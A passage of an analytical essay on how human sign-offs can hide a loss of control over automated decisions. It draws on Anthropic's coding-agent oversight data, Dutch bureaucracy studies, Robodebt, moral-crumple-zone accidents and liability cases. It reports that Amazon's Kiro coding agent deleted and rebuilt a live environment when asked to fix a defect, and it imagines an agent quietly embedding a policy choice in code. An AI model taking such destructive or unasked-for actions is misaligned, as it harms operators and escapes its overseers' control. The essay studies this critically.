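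The survey gives some reason to doubt that experienced users compensate. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy reviewed individual actions more closely or used more safeguards. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. This doesn't rule out that they watched the agents more closely, which is different from reading prompts.

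It's also uncertain that experience causes the change. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keen on automation from the start, while more hesitant users may have left or used the product less. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

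The company's figures for its own staff come closer to showing change over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success suggests the agent improved and gave people less to correct. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and staff could also have become more willing to let mistakes pass, so the fall in interventions is as ambiguous as a fall in the benefits office's override rate.

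Developers can also reject the agent's work after it has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, shows that only about 60% of the agents' code ends up in the versions users save to their projects. The agent may have rewritten some of the missing code itself. Developers chose to discard the rest, but a permission log doesn't record those decisions. If a developer allows an edit and deletes it an hour later, the log still shows the approval.

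### Who makes the decisions in a session

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to measure directly how decisions are divided between people and AI coding agents. Its study of persistent returns to expertise covered about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Of all these records, the study comes closest to measuring the human share of decisions, because it covers both the choices that shape a task and the detailed steps that follow.

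An AI classifier reads each session's transcript, lists the meaningful decisions and attributes each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorts them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in a session.

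The study also compared these shares with the number of actions the agent took per instruction. Each instruction set off about eight actions when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. As one would expect, the agent did more on its own when it made more of the decisions, which is some evidence that the classifier detects a real difference between sessions.

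It is weaker evidence that the 70% and 20% figures are accurate. Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records, such as whether a session changed any code, and against a stronger model, which agreed with them on most sessions. But code changes don't show whose idea they were, and two models may make the same mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably, so there is no firm standard for testing the classifiers.

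A decision attributed to a person in the transcript may have begun with the agent. When Claude Code stops on its own, it most often does so (35% of the time) to offer the user a choice between approaches it has proposed. A user who picks the first one has in a sense decided, but the agent chose the options and may have recommended one. In the farming trial, analysts usually took the side the agent argued for. If people took half of their planning decisions from the agent's suggestions without weighing them, their own judgement would account for 35% of planning decisions, not 70%.

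The opposite error is also possible. A developer with firm views about code may leave the details to the agent because she knows it will do what she would have done, and she would step in if it didn't. The classifier would attribute those decisions to Claude, although they partly depend on her.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which the agent runs from a script or a schedule. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Nobody is there to make execution decisions during these sessions, so if they accounted for a third of all execution decisions, the human share would fall from 20% to about 13%. The effect on planning is harder to guess, because a person may have planned the whole job before starting it.

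Combining the two percentages into a single human share requires choosing how to weight them. In a session with five planning decisions and five execution decisions, people would make 45% of the total at the average rates. If the classifier split the same execution work into 20 decisions instead of five, their share would drop to 30%, even though nobody had behaved differently. Counting decisions equally also gives the choice of a file name as much weight as the choice of what to build.

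Anthropic reports the 70% and 20% as averages for the whole period, so they don't show whether the human share was falling. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%, so a change in the average could come from people using the agent for different work. To detect a loss of influence, Anthropic would have to use the same classifier throughout and compare the same kinds of task across periods.

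## Decisions made in the design of the system

In a public agency, planning and execution can happen years apart and in different departments, whereas the transcript of a coding session records both. Someone decides how the software will treat a kind of claim, and officers later sign off individual claims. The log of their sign-offs therefore starts after the most far-reaching choices have been made.

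### From the officer to the system designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the standard account of decisions made in the design of a system. It begins with the street-level bureaucrat, Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has real latitude over what those citizens get. It then follows two Dutch agencies through several decades of computerisation.

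Officials in the student grants department once judged whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. Their wide discretion also let them act on prejudice. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education, and women could get less than men on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes.

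The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officers could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". A law of 1986 then set out the assessment in such detail that the computer decided alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. A count of officers' approvals would have kept pace with applications until 1986, even though officers had lost most of their influence over decisions before then.

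The handling of traffic fines changed abruptly in 1990. Until then, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could decide any case that remained. Since then, cameras have recorded number plates and a central agency has sent out fixed fines without anyone looking at the case. Drivers who could show that a road sign was missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law did not allow this.

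Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officers' discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. They decide which definitions to use, how to interpret vague terms in the law and which agencies' data to link. In the student grants system, they programmed in a reading of the travel expenses rules that the administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every file rather than just one officer's.

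Two agencies are a small sample, and Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to "decision factories" that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reviews the later research, which confirms only part of the thesis. Inspectors in a 2004 study lost leeway to their computers but behaved strategically to keep some of it. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) found that front-line discretion had survived but was hidden from managers and lawyers, who now dealt with the front line through reports and data instead of in person. The Polish counsellors who picked answers to get the profile they wanted fit that description. So designers gained power, but officers kept some of theirs, and what they kept became harder to check.

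The effect on citizens is less clear. *Digital discretion*, a literature review, suggests that moving discretion into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. It also notes that little research exists on whether the move changes policy outcomes.

Formal authority hasn't moved. Zouridis and colleagues point out that a minister or senior manager must still approve each new application or data link. At the Dutch traffic fines agency, a small group of developers in a separate building proposes changes and managers agree which to adopt, though in practice the developers steer much of the work. These approvals are also sign-offs, and they raise the same doubt about how much the manager understood.

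### What the design settles before anyone opens a file

Designers first choose what the system predicts. Ji describes the choice of targets, proxies and categories as discretionary and full of value judgements. Suppose the benefits office wants to find fraud, but trains its software on past cases in which it recovered money. The software will learn to pick out people who repay, including some who made honest mistakes, and will miss some who cheated successfully.

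The design also determines which cases reach an officer. In the Netherlands, computers decide about 90% of 11 million annual tax returns, according to Zouridis and colleagues, and fraud-risk rules select the rest for officials. In 2014, a computer made 77% of child benefit decisions. Staff got the others because the system had flagged a risk of fraud, or because the data were incomplete in a case with an international element. The officials' override rate covers only the harder cases that the software passed to them, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

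The information an officer sees on screen may result from a long series of earlier steps. The Dutch tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to calculate means-tested benefits. Officials at those agencies see the figure but not the choices that produced it. In both the tax and child benefit systems, the decision rules had accumulated over so many years that even IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the software.

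Whoever sets staffing levels decides how fast the queue moves, as in the Polish offices that allowed about seven minutes for an interview. Someone also chooses the default, which is what happens if nobody acts. In Australia, this seemingly technical choice produced most of the debts in the scheme described below.

### One change of cut-off against 200 overrides

The effect of a score cut-off is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the benefits office's software gives each of 10,000 applicants a risk score out of 100 and recommends refusal at 70 or above. If 8% of applicants score between 60 and 70, a manager who lowers the cut-off to 60 changes the recommendation from payment to refusal in 800 cases. Officers who override 2% of recommendations change 200. The manager has therefore changed four times as many recommendations as all the officers combined, and the sign-offs contain no record of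 that change.

Officers could still resist. To cancel the change they would have to override all 800 new refusals, which with their usual 2% of the other 9,200 cases would push the override rate to almost 10%. If they carry on overriding 2% of everything, this happens to the 800:

| Applicants scoring between 60 and 70 | Cut-off at 70 | Cut-off at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's recommendation | Pay all 800 | Refuse all 800 |
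| Overrides | 16 | 16 |
| Applicants refused | 16 | 784 |
| Sign-offs | 800 | 800 |

These figures can also be used to estimate how often officers deferred. An officer with a settled view of a file must disagree with one of the two recommendations, since one is to pay and the other to refuse. If the applicants before and after the change are alike, officers acting on their own views would have made 800 overrides in this band over the two periods. They made 32, so they deferred in 768 of 800 disagreements, or 96%. A change of cut-off works much like the coin flip in the farming trial, provided the office recorded when it made the change.

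The 96% may have an innocent explanation. Officers may see the cut-off as office policy and think their job is to apply it. In that case, they are following their manager more than the machine, and whether people have lost control depends on how the manager chose the cut-off of 60.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid social security, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It is the best-documented case of officials redesigning a system so that staff had much less to decide. A royal commission took evidence from 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report.

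The system compared the pay employers had reported to the tax office for each person, over a year or part of one, with the income that person had declared to the Department of Human Services each fortnight while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the whole period and treated the result as fortnightly income.

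A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. If her employer reported the full year as her period of work, averaging turns her A$13,000 into A$500 in each of 26 fortnights, and she seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. She owes nothing, because the law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight.

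#### The checks that officials removed

Under the old process, the department found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn's 2017 report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply pay details. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often with the person's agreement.

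Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers about people's earnings and told people to prove the earnings themselves, sometimes from five years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of cases it used to investigate in a year.

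Averaging became the default for anyone who didn't supply better information. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging. Some of them had replied and confirmed a correct annual total without being warned how the system would use it. *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (The New Daily, 2022) reported that the general manager for customer compliance told the commission she knew by around September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than intended.

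The department changed the rule before it automated the work. Glenn found that from July 2015, a year before the online system's first limited release, staff applied the new rule by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. That is five times the old annual number. Anyone counting the cases that people handled would have seen human involvement grow fivefold while the department was removing the checks that required those people to make decisions.

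In January 2017 the department's secretary told staff that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. That July, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explained that the formula was the same but the information going into it was different. Glenn had concluded in April that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, but in 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly amount.

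#### Who decided

Officials at the department devised the scheme and put it to ministers in February 2015, in a minute saying the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed they should develop it and work on the necessary legal changes. By 3 March the proposal stated that no legislation was required, and it didn't mention averaging. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

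The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had deliberately misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred to it, including Morrison. The committee's approval therefore had the same weakness as an officer's click on a summary screen, because the document left out the most important feature.

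#### What staff could still change

Staff could correct individual debts, for instance when someone produced payslips, but even this was difficult. The QLDR's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions until 2017, said in evidence that staff had no training in reviewing averaged debts and that debts no longer came with an explanation.

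They had much less influence over the rule. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to the secretary in February 2017 to say that the secretary was being misled. Senior officials met her and assured her they were considering her suggestions, but she retired in July convinced that nothing would change, The Canberra Times reported.

Members of the appeals tribunal had legal authority over each case, but their rulings didn't change the system either. They set aside a number of debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those debts and kept using averages for others. When one woman challenged the method in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt using other evidence, hoping to reduce it to zero and end the case. The government stopped relying on averages alone only after the Solicitor-General's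 advice and a second court case. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Robodebt is an extreme case because the rule was unlawful and some officials concealed the problem. It can't show how often agencies go wrong like this, but it shows that a system can allow corrections in individual cases for years while the rule that causes the errors stays in place.

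### When a score counts as the decision

In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This went some way towards treating an upstream choice as a decision in law. The court saw that, under the opposite reading, the lender generally couldn't explain the score to a refused applicant, and the credit agency could but would have no duty to, because it would not have made a decision.

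The judgment doesn't give a percentage for "strongly", so national courts have to decide on the facts. An approval log won't settle the question, but the lender's refusals after a change in the scoring formula might. If they change with the scores while the applicants stay much the same, the score is determining the outcome.

The same court ruled on the applicant's right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be. If the agency claims that the explanation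 would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh its interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

Both rulings protect individuals who ask about their own case, but neither makes an agency justify its cut-off to everyone it affects. A broader legal definition of automated decision-making might help. A chapter from the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* includes systems that only recommend a decision, guide an official through the facts or automate part of the fact-finding. Under that definition, the benefits office's software is making automated decisions no matter how many officers sign off.

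### Rules as a form of human control

Anton van den Hengel, who directs an Australian AI research centre, argues that machines shouldn't be blamed for Robodebt because the scheme involved no AI, only human decisions applied at scale (Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). If he is right, moving decisions out of the case file doesn't reduce human control, because people still make them, but earlier and for more cases at once.

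There is a strong case for having people set the rule instead of reviewing each case. Suppose a panel spends 200 hours choosing the cut-off that affects 800 applicants. That is 15 minutes per applicant, compared with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on an average denial. The panel can also examine patterns that no single file contains, such as whether the refusals fall mainly on women. Gaube and colleagues cite fairness between groups as an example of what overseers have to monitor across many decisions. A rule also treats the student who arrives by car the same as the one who parks around the corner.

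Bovens and Zouridis cite some evidence for this view from a 2000 study of comparable agencies by Groothuis and Svensson. The study found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Organisations collect sign-offs in this halfway arrangement, in which an official works through a screen. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that it may be only the third-best option, behind both full automation and the old street-level office.

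The argument is right in principle, and the human share of decisions already includes careful choices about rules. But 200 hours of thought about a cut-off matter little if the people who approve it don't know what it does. Having an accountable person at the top doesn't protect against this if the papers leave out the choice that will settle most cases. Ministers were accountable for Robodebt, but the proposal that the Cabinet committee approved didn't mention the averaging.

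People outside the agency also need to be able to find the rule and challenge it. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debts, and the tribunal's first-level decisions against averaging weren't published, so later applicants couldn't use them. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed in 2002 that agencies put their decision trees online and that parliaments review how officials translate laws into software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts and give people a clear path to review. It also recommended genuine consultation with front-line staff during design, which might have brought objections like Taylor's to light before the scheme began. Publishing the rules can be hard, as in the Dutch tax and child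 benefit systems, where even in-house experts can't isolate them.

Even the designers of a good public rule won't foresee every case. Bovens and Zouridis would add hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the software ignores. Reviewing these objections could be a far better use of officers' time than approving every file. Officers who spend 2.4 minutes on each of 10,000 files would have 48 minutes for each of 500 objections. But people have to object, and in the Robodebt pilots more than half didn't respond at all. An office that relies on objections would also need to check a random sample of the people who don't object.

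The case for rules depends on people writing them. Zouridis and colleagues expected AI to replace software engineers and data analysts in turn, and coding agents now do much of their work. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, people made most of the planning decisions but left most of the execution to the agent. Turning a legal term into code can look like execution, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, designers exercise their discretion when they do it.

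Suppose an official asks an agent to program the income test, and the agent fills in missing fortnights with an average so that the code runs without gaps. The official tests the program and approves it because it works, perhaps without noticing that it contains a policy choice. If she has given the agent standing permission to deploy its own changes, she may not see the choice at all. The rule then applies to all 10,000 applicants with a human signature but possibly no human judgement behind it. She could more easily notice the choice if she had written down how to treat missing fortnights before seeing any code.

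## Why the nominal operator takes the blame

If that income test wrongly refuses thousands of people, investigators will quickly find the official's approval, because it has her name and a time on it. They will have much more trouble finding out how the averaging got into the code. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls someone in this position a **moral crumple zone**, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

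A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in an automated system, the nearest operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, so people continue to think the technology is sound. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of what operators can see and when they have to step in.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe. They accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Automatic systems shut down the reactor, as designed, and started auxiliary pumps.

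Two other faults defeated this backup. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Staff had also left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, which blocked the auxiliary water, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With many alarms sounding, they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining auxiliary pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

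Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems and recommended more attention to how people interact with control systems. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". In a television documentary 20 years later, a journalist said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

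He may well have been right, and Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people's choices mattered in the same way. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. If they had shut it down, or if the designers had put an indicator on the closed valves, the operators might never have faced the decision they got wrong.

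### Air France Flight 447

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's controls send instructions to computers, which move the control surfaces. Normally the computers override any input that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If a sensor fails, the plane can switch to a mode without this protection.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on a flight over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded, but he kept pulling, although recovering from a stall requires pointing the nose down.

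The design made his mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. The angle at which the wings met the air reached 41 degrees, when it should have been about 3. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action set off the warning. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

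Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, and she cites research showing that manual skills fade when automation takes over. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew. American news outlets began their stories with the pilots. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

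Formal rules also direct blame toward the pilot. For decades, US regulations have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even as computers took over most of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a handover goes badly, no certified component has failed, and the pilot is the obvious one to blame.

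In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal took a different view of Flight 447. It convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Airways reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", which the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks such as sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000.

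The verdict may not stand. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's highest court, and notes that the public prosecutor had argued against the judges' conclusion. A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The pilots died in the crash, so no court could try them, but the judges could have convicted the companies without calling them solely responsible. If the conviction survives, it will be a clear example of blame moving from the pilots to the companies, though it came almost 17 years after the crash.

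### The Uber test car in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, the operator survived. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds. This timeline follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

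| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have had Herzberg in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but held off braking |
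| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

Vasquez could have prevented the death. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone streamed a television show throughout. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app Uber's employees used while the show played on a phone on the passenger seat, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*, but in either case she wasn't watching the road.

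But by the time the system recognised the emergency, nobody could have stopped the car. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, so that a false alarm could resolve itself or the operator could act. After that second it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash altogether, and it couldn't. Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez to spot the danger before the software did.

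Uber had made this more difficult. The software couldn't anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect that. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her previous positions. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a later closed-course test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

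About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the footage. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

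The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the collision. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company.

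Criminal responsibility fell on Vasquez alone. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later declined to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

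Vasquez is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than the Three Mile Island operators, because she had good information available and wasn't looking at it. Her case does show that an operator who is partly at fault can still take more than her share of the blame. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, so Uber had reason to plan for it.

### How far the cases generalise

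These accidents suggest that the operator takes the blame because she is the last person to act and anyone can understand her mistake from a headline. Investigators may need months to find the design choices that led to it.

Elish's cases can't show how often operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, because she chose them to illustrate an idea and all of them were famous. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to list system failures without regard to who took the blame, then have independent experts judge how much control each operator had. Elish also limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

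Her own counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly entered an incorrect series of commands, the machine could release radiation while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

Elish suggests three reasons the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians could not know anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain, and the machine had failed to do what its designers intended. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, by contrast, the operators knew something was wrong and the automation largely worked as designed. Her account implies that operators are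 most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and the automation worked as designed. The prediction is useful, but she derived it from the cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

### Experiments on responsibility

Experiments can keep the failure the same and change only the operator's role. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel by having 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

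Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. There was no significant difference between participants with two, four and six actions, so a little real choice seems to have been enough. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change significantly, which suggests that participants did not simply shift the responsibility they no longer felt onto the developer.

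The group with one action was much like an officer who can only approve or reject a recommendation. They rejected the action in 22 of 700 decisions, about 3%. They made the most accurate decisions, because the AI had always left the correct action available when there was one, but they felt least responsible for the results.

Feeling responsible is different from being blamed. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage tool that misclassified a hospital patient, who then died. The participants rated how responsible the tool was, along with the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

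In the first experiment, some participants read that the nurse had to authorise each decision, and others read that she stepped in only when necessary. The two groups held her almost equally responsible. Her rating differed greatly only when the tool ran without human control, and was presumably much lower in that case.

The second experiment also varied the quality of the design. A good design responded reliably to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the design failed this standard, participants put more responsibility on the IT staff and the board. The abstract describes this as blame shifting up the hierarchy, but "spreading" would be more accurate, since the nurse's rating did not change significantly. The effects were modest, accounting for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff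 and 3% for the board.

So an overseer without a real choice may feel less responsible, while onlookers blame her as much as if she had one. Neither study measured both reactions to the same accident, and reading about a fictional nurse is very different from following a real death in the news.

### Does blame keep the signature in place?

These findings suggest one reason why sign-offs might continue after the people signing have lost control of the decisions. A signature makes it easy to say who was responsible. If a benefits office cuts the time for each file until officers cannot read the files, it may still want them to sign, because without those signatures its managers would be the next to be blamed. On this hypothesis, the number of sign-offs stays level partly because signatures protect managers, and not only because nobody notices that officers are signing files they have not reviewed.

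Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a mandatory review step often gives an organisation both a legal defence and a moral crumple zone. Their example is a 13-hour outage in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service and instead deleted and rebuilt the live environment. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

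Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented the failure. That is true of the moment of deletion, but whoever granted the permissions could have narrowed them beforehand, as Medsker and Virmani's own recommendations imply. The example also fits the hypothesis poorly because nobody had approved the deletion, though Amazon was still able to point to an engineer. Amazon required two people to approve its engineers' changes but had never extended that rule to AI agents.

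Tesla's example suggests that a company can regard the human as a legal formality. In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A year earlier, as Elish notes, the company had proposed that drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. Neither proves that Tesla wanted someone to blame, and a driver who checks the next lane before signalling does useful work.

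The triage experiments count somewhat against the hypothesis. Participants didn't hold the nurse more responsible when she had authorised the decision herself, so a signature may add little to the blame once everyone knows who was on duty. In an office where 40 people handle thousands of files, though, a signature shows whom to ask about a particular file.

There is also a simpler explanation, which is that European data protection law gives organisations a reason to keep a human step even if nobody ever blames the person who performs it. The recent change in British law could help separate the two motives, because it allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can challenge them. If organisations there keep empty sign-offs on decisions that no longer need them, the blame explanation becomes more plausible. That wouldn't settle the question, because a human step can still spare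 organisations the work of providing the new safeguards.

### When the company pays

Signatures don't reliably protect organisations, because courts sometimes hold companies liable for automated systems. Medsker and Virmani recount *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a customer had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the company responsible for everything on its website and awarded the customer C$812.

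The Air Canada chatbot case is a weak test of whether the nominal operator takes the blame, because no employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so the airline had no operator to blame. Even if an employee had approved it, Air Canada would probably still have had to pay, since employers in common-law countries are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work.

The Benavides case against Tesla is a better test because the car had a driver who was plainly at fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend.

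In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists it as pending on a case page whose latest entry is dated 9 July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

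The verdict is only a partial counterexample, because the driver took most of the blame. But his presence didn't protect the manufacturer from owing a very large sum. Patients likewise sued the insurer Cigna, even though a doctor had signed each denial.

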